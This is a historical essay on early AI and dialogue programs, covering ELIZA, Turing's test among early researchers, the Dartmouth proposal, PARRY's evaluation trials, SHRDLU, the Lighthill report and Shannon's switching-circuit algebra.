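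Garfinkel had his own explanation of why people found such conversations satisfying. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes his work with the hospital group at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. He had been running a similar experiment without a computer since 1946. In a version from the late 1950s, people asked a "counsellor" questions about their personal problems through a microphone and received only random yes or no answers. People still found sense in the answers, often by waiting for a later one to clear up an earlier one.

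Garfinkel thought ELIZA's users did the same kind of work. At a meeting in March 1968, he said that the program supplied only half of each exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist". Eisenmann and colleagues contrast this with Weizenbaum's talk of delusion. In their view, ELIZA's users were doing nothing abnormal, because ordinary conversation also depends on people assuming that the other party makes sense.

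The contrast holds for Weizenbaum's 1976 book but hardly for his 1966 paper. In the paper, he had already written that users supply the background knowledge and insight they think they find in ELIZA, as they also do when talking to people. He also expected users to give up the illusion once they had to make too many excuses to maintain it.

Garfinkel tried to make this happen. Eisenmann and colleagues print one of his 1969 sessions with LYRIC, a teaching program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that ran scripts like ELIZA's. They don't print any of the ELIZA conversations. In the LYRIC session, Garfinkel typed mostly hesitations. When he entered "Well" and a row of dots, the program replied "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." He said he was trying to think and asked for another minute, and it asked him what he thought about it. After a few more pauses, it replied that its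 opinion wasn't important and printed "MACHINE DOWN".

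## How early AI researchers used Turing's test, from the Dartmouth proposal to PARRY

AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s often wrote about Turing's test but hardly ever ran it. Most treated it as a definition of what they hoped to build, or as an answer to people who said machines could never think. In 1972, PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient, became the first program evaluated in an experiment modelled on the test, but its designers soon decided the result had taught them very little.

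### The dictionary of replies

Claude Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950, the month the paper came out. By May 1953 Shannon and the mathematician John McCarthy were editing a book called *Automata Studies*, and they invited Turing to contribute. Turing, who died a year later, declined because he had spent two years on the mathematics of how living things take shape, though he expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly".

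The book appeared in 1956. Its preface, which Gonçalves quotes, discusses "the Turing definition of thinking", although Turing had refused to define thinking. McCarthy and Shannon liked this definition because an observer could apply it without any "metaphysical notions of consciousness". They also thought it was a strong criterion, which no machine of the time could begin to meet.

McCarthy and Shannon objected that a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up each reply in "a suitable dictionary", like a pupil who has memorised the answers to an exam. They thought a better definition of thinking would have to consider how a machine arrives at its replies. McCarthy still cared about this in 1997, when he was disappointed that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov mostly by computing power.

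The dictionary would need an entry for every course the conversation could take, because the right reply to "Why?" depends on what came before. Only the interrogator's words multiply the entries, since the dictionary already determines the machine's. Suppose the interrogator has ten sensible choices for each word, which is at the low end of what Shannon's own 1951 measurements of English imply. The number of entries then grows like this:

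| Words the interrogator has typed | Entries needed | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10⁹ | The number of bits in Turing's forecast for the year 2000 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | The number of atoms in the Earth |
| 80 | 10⁸⁰ | The number of atoms in the observable universe |

Even a slow typist can get through 80 words in five minutes.

Max Newman had made a similar point about chess in the 1952 radio discussion. He said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester machine analyse every possible variation of the game, but that the routine would run for "thousands of millions of years". Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty, but he was somewhat encouraged that the brain manages to think within a reasonable time.

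The computer scientist Stuart Shieber studied the dictionary objection in detail in 2014 and concluded that it was invalid. He argued that the laws of physics rule out such a machine for all but very short tests, because stored replies take up space and no signal from a distant part of the store can travel faster than light.

Whether this answers McCarthy and Shannon depends on what the test is for. If passing the test defines thinking, one imaginary counterexample refutes the definition, even if the machine would be too large to build. But if passing is only evidence of thinking, a machine that cannot be built is no reason to doubt a real one that passes. Turing needed only the weaker claim. The more practical worry is that a small program could fool an undemanding judge. ELIZA did not need a stored reply for every possible conversation, because one of its patterns could match any number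 of sentences.

### The Dartmouth proposal and the Logic Theorist

In August 1955 McCarthy and Shannon wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* with Marvin Minsky and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester. They asked for money for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. The proposal gave the field its name and defined its problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving".

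Gonçalves thinks the four men followed Turing closely here. Like Turing, they judged a machine by its behaviour and used human beings as the standard. But their definition has no interrogator or hidden human, and the machine doesn't have to pass for a person. A machine can also meet the definition in one task at a time, so a program that plays good chess meets it in chess even if it can't discuss the game. A machine that multiplied huge numbers instantly would reveal itself as a machine in Turing's game, but its speed wouldn't count against it under the Dartmouth definition.

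The proposal listed seven topics:

1. Automatic computers, where the authors thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not a lack of speed or memory
2. How to program a computer to use a language
3. Neuron nets, or how to arrange simplified nerve cells so that they form concepts
4. How to measure the size of a calculation
5. Self-improvement
6. Abstractions, or how a machine might form general ideas from what it senses
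7. Randomness and creativity, including a conjecture that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by some controlled randomness

Language was only one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal. The proposal speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, and McCarthy wanted to design an artificial language in which a computer could do this. The aim was to make a machine reason, not to have it converse with an interrogator as in Turing's test.

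Gonçalves contrasts Turing's child machine, which would learn from experience, with the Dartmouth proposal's conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The contrast is fair to the conjecture, but the proposal also covered neuron nets and self-improvement, which both involve machines that change with experience. The proposal was therefore closer to Turing's view of learning than the conjecture suggests.

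The Logic Theorist, the program that was actually running in 1956, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It did not use English. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, at the RAND Corporation in California, developed it with Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh.

One of the theorems says that if a statement *p* implies its own negation, then *p* is false. With → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", it reads:

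(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*

The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and looked for something it already knew that could be turned into it. In this case an axiom will do:

- The axiom is (*A* or *A*) → *A*.
- Putting ¬*p* for *A* gives (¬*p* or ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.
- By definition, "¬*p* or *q*" means the same as "*p* → *q*", so "¬*p* or ¬*p*" becomes "*p* → ¬*p*", and the result is the theorem.

If no such substitution worked, the program looked for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow, and tried to prove that instead. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. A student who did this would be called intelligent, so the Logic Theorist meets the Dartmouth definition for this one task, though it could not have answered any questions in the imitation game.

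Newell and Simon went on to compare a program with people by asking students to think aloud as they solved logic problems, then checking whether the program went through similar steps. This method didn't involve fooling anyone, and it was closer than Turing's test to what McCarthy and Shannon had wanted because it took into account how the program reached its answers.

### Praise for a test that nobody ran

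In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted Turing's paper in *Computers and Thought*, the first widely read collection of AI research. They called it "one of the most cogent and thorough discussions" of whether machines can think, and wrote that the test, despite its flaws, was "the best that has been proposed to date". But the programs in their collection had not taken the test. The book instead gave the number of theorems the Logic Theorist had proved and the kinds of questions BASEBALL could answer.

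In a 1967 textbook, Minsky wrote that he would not recapitulate Turing's replies to the objections against thinking machines, since they amounted to "a satisfactory refutation" of many of them. His definition of AI the following year was close to the Dartmouth one. In 2013 he called the test "a joke, sort of", and said Turing had offered it as only one possible measure of a machine's intelligence, not as the deciding one. Minsky was recalling someone else's intentions late in life, but his account fits the work he supervised, in which the test figures little and neither STUDENT nor SIR was designed to pass for a person.

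Gonçalves concludes that the AI pioneers treated the test as a conceptual foundation and that McCarthy and Minsky "never contemplated" running it. He seems to be right about those two, but he goes too far when he extends this to the other pioneers he quotes. Feigenbaum and Feldman explicitly called the test an experiment for comparing machines with people, although they didn't run it.

Meanwhile, people were starting to use the test's name for exchanges that didn't follow its rules. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, recounts a story from Daniel Bobrow, who wrote STUDENT and had moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman. One Saturday morning, a vice president of the firm wanted the computer for a demonstration and found a note asking people to type their messages into the teletype. A version of ELIZA was answering, and he mistook it for Bobrow. The typescript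 calls this one of the first times a computer had passed "Turing's imitation test", but the vice president wasn't trying to tell a machine from a person and had no reason to suspect a machine.

### How PARRY became angry

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, wanted to explain paranoia by building a working model of it. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) described the first version in "Artificial Paranoia". They proposed to consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists who gave it a diagnostic interview could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's. Paranoia suited this test because psychiatrists agree on it more than on most other diagnoses.

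In Colby's theory, a paranoid person scans every remark for signs that the speaker means harm. PARRY did this by matching words and phrases against stored patterns, and then adjusted three variables, for fear, anger and mistrust:

| What PARRY detected | Example | Effect on the variables |
|---|---|---|
| An open insult | "You are mentally ill" | Anger and mistrust rise |
| A hidden insult | "How is your sex life?" | Anger and mistrust rise |
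| An attempt to control the patient | "You belong in a hospital" | Anger and mistrust rise |
| A direct physical threat | "We will give you electric shock" | Fear and mistrust rise |
| A hint that others might attack | "Does the Mafia know you are here?" | Fear and mistrust rise |
| Goodwill | "I believe what you say is true" | All three fall |
| None of these | An ordinary factual question | All three fall |

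The program calculated mistrust from fear and anger, so no remark triggered it directly. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence from one of several lists, depending on the remark, the topics so far and the levels of the three variables. If anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, PARRY might answer an insult with "Do you know what you are doing?" In the "strong" version, the variables rose faster and the simulated patient had delusions about the Mafia, while the "weak" version only hinted at suspicion. Neither version retained anything from an interview after it ended.

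The variables let an insult early in an interview affect PARRY's reply several lines later, which DOCTOR, ELIZA's therapist script, could not do. But playing a suspicious patient also helped PARRY, much as playing a therapist helped ELIZA. If the program recognised nothing in a remark, it could ask "What do you mean?" or change the subject, as such a patient might well do. In one published interview, a psychiatrist asked why people stared at the patient, and PARRY answered, "What about my looks?"

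### The trial by post

Colby first had psychiatrists rate how paranoid the program and real patients seemed, without telling the psychiatrists that a computer was involved. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) called this a "resemblance test". The judges found the program paranoid, but Colby had not yet asked them to tell it apart from the patients.

*Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes an experiment in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed one patient and PARRY by teletype. The researchers did not tell them about the program, because they wanted ordinary psychiatric interviews rather than trick questions. They then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer. As a check, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association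 for Computing Machinery, who might be able to recognize a program.

| Judges | Replies out of 100 | Right | Wrong | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 | 20 | 51% | about 36–67% |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 | 35 | 48% | about 36–60% |

Popular accounts sometimes get these figures wrong. The computer scientists identified the patients correctly 48 per cent of the time, but History of Information, an online reference site, attributes that score to 33 psychiatrists.

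Both groups came close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the intervals are wide, and the psychiatrists' result is compatible with a true rate of nearly two in three. The judges also shared at most eight pairs of interviews, so one odd patient or one lucky run by the program could have swayed many verdicts. The intervals account for chance in which judges replied, but not for chance in the interviews themselves.

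The bigger weakness is that the judges could not ask anything. They read conversations by people who didn't know a machine was involved, whereas Turing's interrogator chooses questions to expose the machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that their program would fail if experts conducted the interviews themselves, because its grasp of language and its stock of ideas were too limited. So the result shows that short transcripts of polite interviews did not reveal PARRY as a machine, but it is very little evidence of how PARRY would have done in the imitation game.

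### The version that ignored its questions

The best evidence against the trial came from the people who had run it. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, Colby and Hilf (1973) describe a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers mailed the transcripts, paired with patients' interviews, to 200 others. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49 per cent) correctly identified the machine.

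A program that ignored every question had therefore done as well as PARRY. If judges cannot detect even that program, their failure to detect PARRY is not evidence that PARRY understood anything or was a good model of paranoia.

Colby and Hilf got more out of a different question. They asked a further 400 psychiatrists to rate replies from patients and from PARRY for particular symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 9. The differences now showed up clearly:

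- PARRY scored higher than the patients for failure to understand language, disordered thought, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness.
- The patients scored higher for delusions.
- There was no significant difference for fear, depression, mania, signs of brain disease, or the belief that ordinary events refer to oneself.

Of the program's three main variables, only fear came out at a level similar to the patients'. Anger and mistrust were too strong. A designer can use this result to improve the program, for example by making the anger variable rise more slowly, but can't use the finding that 51 per cent of judges guessed right.

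For disordered thought, the patients in the random trial scored 2.99 and the random program about 5.9, while PARRY had scored 3.78 in its own trial. PARRY's rules for choosing replies therefore clearly helped. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY did significantly better than the random version on every dimension they compared, but in their own table the difference in failure to understand language is not statistically significant.

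They had never been keen on Turing's game and thought that neither the man-woman version nor the man-machine version met modern standards of experimental design. They asked judges to spot the machine partly "to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues" in artificial intelligence. So even in the one project of these years that tested a program this way, the researchers decided what to work on next based on the symptom ratings rather than the test.

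### Weizenbaum's typewriter

In July 1974 Joseph Weizenbaum published a mocking letter in *Communications of the ACM*, which had printed his ELIZA paper. He announced a computer model of infantile autism that never responded to what anyone typed, which was how he supposed an autistic patient would behave. The model needed only an electric typewriter, with no computer attached. He claimed to have validated it by Colby's method, letting psychiatrists try it and asking them for a diagnosis.

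The joke is crude about autism, but its logic is sound. If a condition makes people say little, or give answers that don't fit the question, a machine can imitate them without any theory of the condition. The random version of PARRY had already come close to proving this.

That September, Colby answered his critics in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974). He did not name Weizenbaum, but several of the criticisms are close to Weizenbaum's. One was that PARRY was a conjurer's trick, because people who get a few good answers assume there is much more behind them. Colby replied that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two and failed at the third because it knew too little. He agreed that asking judges to spot the machine was not a stringent test, since people will accept almost anything over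 a teletype as human.

Colby took more seriously the charge that PARRY seemed paranoid only because somebody had written paranoid sentences for it, which would make the theory behind the program unnecessary. He pointed to the random version, which used the same sentences and did worse on disordered thought. This answers the charge only in part. It shows that some rule for matching replies to remarks is better than none, but a set of keywords like ELIZA's might also have beaten the random version. To support Colby's theory that paranoia is a defence against humiliation, PARRY would have needed to beat a program with sensible rules that didn't involve humiliation.

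In response to the complaint that his tests were too easy, he cited new ratings of how well the program understood language. The latest version scored 5.48 out of 9, compared with 5.25 for its predecessor and 7.42 for real patients. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap with real patients. He asked for suggestions of stronger tests and complained, with some justice, that AI researchers had not tested many of their models enough.

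PARRY and a version of ELIZA also talked to each other over the ARPANET in 1972. In one exchange, PARRY told ELIZA that it had a one-track mind. When ELIZA asked what made it think so, PARRY started talking about going to the track, apparently because it took the word to mean a racetrack. Shrager (2026) reports in *PARRY Parries Again* that this ELIZA was a descendant of Bernie Cosell's Lisp version, not Weizenbaum's own program. In April 2026 Lars Brinkhoff got PARRY running again from a copy of a 1974 Stanford system, and Rupert Lane, who had helped restore ELIZA, copied and pasted messages between PARRY and Weizenbaum's original ELIZA. Now that PARRY works again, someone could run the harder trial that Colby and Hilf expected it to fail, in which the judges ask the questions.

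## SHRDLU and the attempt to join grammar, reasoning and action

Earlier programs that dealt with meaning had nearly always handled one sentence at a time, and Winograd complained in 1973 that people hardly ever use language that way. His program, SHRDLU, could hold a conversation. The user typed English at a terminal, and SHRDLU moved blocks and pyramids with a simulated arm on a display screen, answered questions about them and explained what it had done. Winograd wrote it at MIT in less than two years. His doctoral thesis on it, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), came out as a book in 1972.

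SHRDLU operated in a microworld, a small artificial domain for which a programmer can supply all the relevant facts. This one contained a table, a box, a hand and some toys. Objects could not turn or tip over, and each one rested on whatever was directly under its centre, so the program could not interpret even a simple bridge. SHRDLU started every session with the size, shape, colour and position of everything in the scene.

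SHRDLU had a vocabulary of 200 words and needed about 80,000 words of memory on a PDP-10. That is 2.9 million bits, about 17 times the storage capacity Turing had given for the Manchester machine. It took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence.

### Three parts that call one another

Winograd wrote the grammar as a set of programs. An ordinary rule might define a sentence as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. In SHRDLU this rule became a procedure that looked for a noun phrase and then a verb phrase, giving up as soon as either was missing and reporting success if it found both. This is formally equivalent to LUNAR's network parser.

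Procedures are useful for awkward words such as "and", which had its own program. When the parser met "and", this program interrupted it and looked for another phrase of the kind just completed. In "The giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the program immediately found a second noun. In "The giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", it looked first for a noun and then for a noun phrase, failed at both, and then found a verb phrase.

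The second part consisted of about a dozen semantic routines, each a specialist in one type of phrase. They turned phrases into small programs. For "a red cube", the noun-phrase specialist began at the noun and worked leftwards, producing a program that looks for an object *X* such that:

- *X* is a block
- *X* has equal dimensions
- *X* is red

Working leftwards lets an adjective's definition depend on the noun, which matters for "big", since a big flea is smaller than a little elephant. The specialists also discarded combinations of senses that didn't fit together. "Green" can mean coloured green, unripe or inexperienced, and "ball" can mean a toy or a party. Of the six combinations, only the green-coloured toy makes sense.

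The reasoning part used a reduced version of PLANNER, a language that Carl Hewitt had designed at MIT. PLANNER represents facts and methods as procedures for reaching goals. If the goal is for a block to have nothing on top of it, PLANNER first checks whether this is already true, and if it isn't, calls a procedure that moves things off the block. If one method fails, PLANNER goes back and tries another.

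SHRDLU began working out what a sentence meant before it had finished parsing it. As soon as the parser completed a noun phrase, it called the semantic specialist, which could call PLANNER to find out whether any such object existed. If the result was bad, the parser went back and tried a different structure. Winograd compared this to how people read "He gave the boy plants to water". They don't stop to consider "boy plants" as a kind of plant, although they would accept "house plants".

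### One command from start to finish

At the start of the published dialogue, the user had SHRDLU pick up a big red block. Two inputs later, with the red block still in the hand, the user told it to "find a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and then to "put it into the box". This is how SHRDLU handled the order:

1. The input routine looked up the words. It took the endings off "taller" and "holding" to find "tall" and "hold" in the dictionary.
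2. The parser recognised "find" as an order and the long phrase about the block as its object. The program for "and" then found a second order, beginning with "put". SHRDLU treats joined orders as separate sentences, except that it prints only one "OK", at the end.
3. The dictionary entry for "one" is a program that searches the recent conversation for a description to borrow. Here it borrowed "block". "You" always means the robot, so the specialist asked PLANNER for all blocks in the robot's hand. It got exactly one, the red block, which is what "the" requires.
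4. The specialist built a program for the whole object: find an *X* such that *X* is a block and *X* is taller than the red block. PLANNER worked out the heights from the stored sizes.
5. "It" could refer to the taller block or the red one. SHRDLU gives a higher rating to the object of a main clause than to a phrase inside a subordinate clause, so it chose the taller block and printed a message about this assumption. If the ratings had been too close, it would have listed both and asked the user to choose.
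6. The second order became a goal for PLANNER, to put a suitable block into the box. The program chose a tall blue one.

The hand was full, so PLANNER had to break the goal into smaller ones. In Winograd's simplified account of the procedures, the plan would look roughly like this:

- Find an empty space in the box.
- Grasp the blue block.
  - Get rid of the red block.
    - Find a space on the table, move the hand there and let go.
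  - Clear the top of the blue block, if anything is on it.
  - Move the hand to the blue block and take hold.
- Move the hand to the space in the box.
- Let go.

If there had been no room on the table for the red block, PLANNER could have dropped that step and tried to put the block somewhere else. Nothing moved on the screen until the plan was complete. The arm then carried it out using only three basic actions (move, grasp and let go), and SHRDLU printed "OK".

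This exchange meets all four standards of understanding applied to such programs. SHRDLU replied appropriately, translated the English into a formal query, inferred which block was tall enough, and acted. STUDENT and LUNAR had met the first three standards within their own subjects, but neither could carry out an order in a scene.

SHRDLU also kept a record of its larger goals and the goal that each one served. Later in the dialogue, the user asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, and it answered "To get rid of it." As the user kept asking why, SHRDLU went up through the record one goal at a time. It had removed the pyramid to clear a red cube, which it then put on a green cube to build a stack. Its last answer was "Because you asked me to." These explanations accurately described what the program had done, whereas ELIZA's replies involved no reasoning that it could have explained.

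### When the scene settles the grammar

SHRDLU used the same machinery to choose between the two readings of "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". When the parser took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase, PLANNER found no such pyramid and the specialist reported a failure. The parser then tried "the blue pyramid" by itself, which matched one object. "The block in the box" also matched one, presumably the blue block from the earlier command. Bar-Hillel had argued that a translator needs facts about the world to choose the right meaning, and Winograd had supplied them for one tabletop.

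SHRDLU could not always work out what the user meant from the scene. When the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it asked whether this meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. In another case, SHRDLU had just mentioned "the green pyramid" when the user asked "what color is it?" The program assumed that nobody would ask the colour of something that had just been called green, so it looked further back in the conversation and chose a different object.

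### Did it work for anyone else?

Winograd wanted SHRDLU to understand any reasonable sentence that a stranger typed using its vocabulary. As evidence, he gave a dialogue of more than forty exchanges, with notes on the feature each one demonstrated. The dialogue shows an impressive range, but a demonstration of features cannot show how often SHRDLU would fail on a stranger's sentences. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, considered Woods's LUNAR one of the most robust systems in actual use, because its performance depended less than that of other systems on the particular question asked.

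People who saw SHRDLU at MIT disagree about how well it worked. *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page of their recollections, quotes Henry Baker as saying that it crashed "a lot". Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student there, remembered that the original "ran like a top and never broke", and that a version he and others rewrote in about 1972 was "utterly robust". Vaughan Pratt could not get SHRDLU to respond sensibly in 1974. He also reported that Michael Fischer, who was on Winograd's thesis committee, never had a chance to try the program.

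McDonald's account helps explain Pratt's experience. In the rush before his thesis defence, Winograd corrected some of the machine code directly and never made the same changes in the source. His colleagues therefore kept using the copy he had built, which gradually stopped working as MIT changed its operating system. This doesn't explain Baker's crashes. McDonald may have had better luck partly because he knew the program well. All of them were also recalling events from many years earlier.

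The faults in modern versions are weak evidence about the original, because the conversion may have introduced them. Students at the University of Missouri–Rolla converted the program for newer computers around 2000, but *SHRDLU resurrection* calls the result "fairly brittle and easily crashable". The converted program accepts one of the famous orders only if the user leaves out "will you please", and then stacks two blocks instead of three. *SHRDLU*, from the programmer milesd, is a version of the same conversion that runs today and can list the blocks on the table.

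### Why it stayed on the table

SHRDLU's definition of "pick up" was a procedure for grasping a toy and raising the hand. Wilks pointed out that this would not help anybody understand "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". In his view, Winograd had programmed one case of picking something up rather than the meaning of the verb. He also doubted that SHRDLU's simple categories would still work if "block" could mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition as well as a toy.

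Wilks also thought SHRDLU's reasoning was too tidy for ordinary language. In "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", a reader takes "several" to mean the women, because people who have been shot tend to fall. That inference relies on a rule of thumb, whereas in the blocks world a conclusion either followed or it didn't. Wilks admitted that nobody had shown that SHRDLU's methods could not handle such cases, but nobody had extended the program to handle them either.

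Someone would have had to extend SHRDLU to a new subject by hand. Its programs and data for English took up 22,500 words of memory, and its knowledge of blocks, including the dictionary, took up another 16,500. Winograd argued that the language programs did not depend on the subject and reported that people had already adapted them to other uses. But a new subject still needed its own word definitions, categories and procedures, and most subjects are much larger than toy blocks on a table.

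Letting the parts call one another freely probably made this harder. The parser could use a fact about a pyramid partway through parsing a sentence, but a change to one procedure could affect any other that relied on it. SHRDLU also couldn't inspect its own procedures to answer questions. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it replied "I don't know", and when told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and reported that it couldn't. The information that made the attempt fail was somewhere in those procedures.

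SHRDLU could accept only a few kinds of new information. The user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program used the definition to find steeples and to build one. It could also store what the user liked. But it did not learn from experience in the way Turing had hoped machines would. Winograd deliberately kept this part of the program small because he thought it was easy to make a program store separate facts but very hard to make it relate a new fact to what it already had, as people do.

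SHRDLU's English also had gaps. It would misunderstand "Build a stack and use three cubes in it" because it treated the two halves as separate orders. It could not tell that "strict" describes the law in "strict gun law" while "stolen" describes the gun in "stolen gun law". It took "I like a red block" to mean that the user liked all red blocks.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, spent two months on his survey. The council published it with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

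Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots, which included programs for chess and toy blocks. He thought the first two had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that the bridge was failing. He counted machine translation among "the most notorious disappointments". Recent work had suggested that a program could use language only if it stored very detailed knowledge of its subject, and he took this as a bad sign for any translation program versatile enough to sell.

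Some researchers told Lighthill that SHRDLU had restored their optimism, so he added a postscript about it. He called the thesis exceptionally good and a pleasure to read, and expected it to influence the psychology of language most of all. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for "slow conversation" about a tabletop. He wrote that the "combinatorial explosion" would severely hinder the same methods on a wider subject.

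The explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Winograd had discussed it himself, noting that a sentence containing four words with three meanings each has 81 possible interpretations, and one with ten such words has 59,049. SHRDLU kept the number down by discarding senseless combinations phrase by phrase. Lighthill did not estimate how many interpretations would remain after this process on a larger subject. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that this part of Lighthill's argument seemed "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far improved methods would go.

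Lighthill was right that SHRDLU would not grow into a general system, but combinatorial explosion seems to be at most part of the reason. A faster computer would not have helped it with the bags on the platform, because nobody had given it the relevant meaning. Lighthill was also right that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century. Language models that can talk about almost anything arrived about twenty years after that, and they get most of their knowledge from training rather than from hand-written procedures.

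In the other replies, Sutherland objected to Lighthill's remark that "one swallow does not make a summer", because Winograd had built on ten years of earlier work, including PLANNER and Lisp. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, pointed out that some of the ideas came from elsewhere. He had first met one of them, the principle that a program cannot finish the grammar before starting on the meaning, in computational linguistics sixteen years earlier. He called machine translation a failure as technology but not as an intellectual activity. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought SHRDLU the most impressive achievement of artificial intelligence so far, and valued it as a precise theory of how people might understand language.

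Donald Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's research group, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. One of them, McCarthy, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill did, however, cite Winograd's thesis by title and discuss it at length. According to the introduction to the online edition, Lighthill's report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in the field among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade.

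### Winograd gives up the approach

Winograd was losing faith in SHRDLU at about the same time. According to Wilks, Winograd had stopped working on it by December 1974 and started a new system based on entirely different principles. In a survey lecture the year before, he had put SHRDLU in the "first generation" of language programs and described other people's work as the second. Wilks found this odd, since nobody had published a criticism of the program or shown that it was fundamentally wrong. He partly blamed fashion, and repeated a "cynical American professor's" remark that AI researchers fall in love with somebody's work every year or two and later fall out of love with it, without a reason for either.

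In answers sent to *SHRDLU resurrection* in 2004, Winograd recalled that the limits he met in trying to extend the program beyond microworlds were "the key opening" to the philosophical views he developed with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister. In their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, they argued that people understand words against a background of shared practices, which nobody can fully set out as facts and rules. If they were right, adding more procedures to SHRDLU would never have been enough to make it understand words as people do.

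In the same answers, Winograd saw "fundamental gulfs" between the way SHRDLU worked and whatever goes on in human brains. He thought researchers had made little progress in crossing them, and that the science might need decades or more. Meanwhile, he expected progress from programs that covered a limited subject or, like translation systems, didn't have to match human performance.

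## How logic and circuit design shaped the first computers

SHRDLU ran on a PDP-10, a general-purpose computer. Nobody had designed its circuits or memory to handle English. The design went back to the relay circuits of telephone exchanges and the wartime demand for faster arithmetic. Mathematical logic also contributed, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

### Shannon's algebra of relays

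A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. In the 1930s, telephone exchanges and factory motor controls contained large networks of relays. Engineers designed these networks mostly by "cut and try", meeting one requirement first and then adding contacts until the circuit met the others. The result was seldom the simplest possible circuit, and it often contained "sneak circuits", which were unintended paths for the current.

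Claude Shannon worked out a better method in his master's thesis at MIT, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1940). He finished the thesis in August 1937 and published a version of it the next year (Shannon, 1938), but the title page is dated 1940, when he received the degree. He showed that relay circuits obey Boolean algebra, which George Boole had devised for logic in the nineteenth century. This algebra uses the values true and false and the operations *and*, *or* and *not*.

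Suppose a lamp should light when switches A and B are both closed, or when A and C are both closed. The obvious circuit has two branches side by side, one with A and B in a row and the other with A and C in a row. It takes four contacts, because A needs one in each branch. But in Boolean algebra

(A and B) or (A and C) = A and (B or C)

so a single contact for A, followed by B and C side by side, does the same job with three.

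Shannon proved laws like this one by checking every case. If A is open, no current gets through either circuit. If A is closed, both circuits conduct whenever B or C is closed. Each letter in a formula stands for one contact, so a shorter formula needs fewer contacts. In one example, Shannon shortened a formula from 13 letters to 6.

His notation looks backwards to a modern reader. He gave each circuit a "hinderance", which is 0 when the circuit is closed and 1 when it is open:

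| | Shannon's notation | Modern notation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed circuit | open circuit |
| 1 | open circuit | closed circuit |
| + | in series (one after the other) | in parallel (side by side) |
| × | in parallel | in series |
| The four-contact circuit | (A + B)(A + C) | AB + AC |
| The three-contact circuit | A + BC | A(B + C) |

The modern version of the law holds in ordinary algebra, but Shannon's does not. He admitted that people find sums easier to handle than products for this reason. Both versions are valid, because any law of Boolean algebra remains true if one swaps 0 with 1 and + with ×. The 1958 Bell Labs paper *Synthesis of Series-Parallel Network Switching Functions* uses the modern convention and calls it the dual of Shannon's.

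The thesis ends with designs that include an electric combination lock, a vote counter and a circuit that adds binary numbers. The adder matters most for computers. When two binary digits are added, the sum digit is 1 if one of them is 1 but not both, and there is a carry if both are 1. Both rules can be written with *and*, *or* and *not*, so a network of switches can do arithmetic. Shannon also noticed that, conversely, circuits could represent logical relations, but he considered this unimportant for his purpose.

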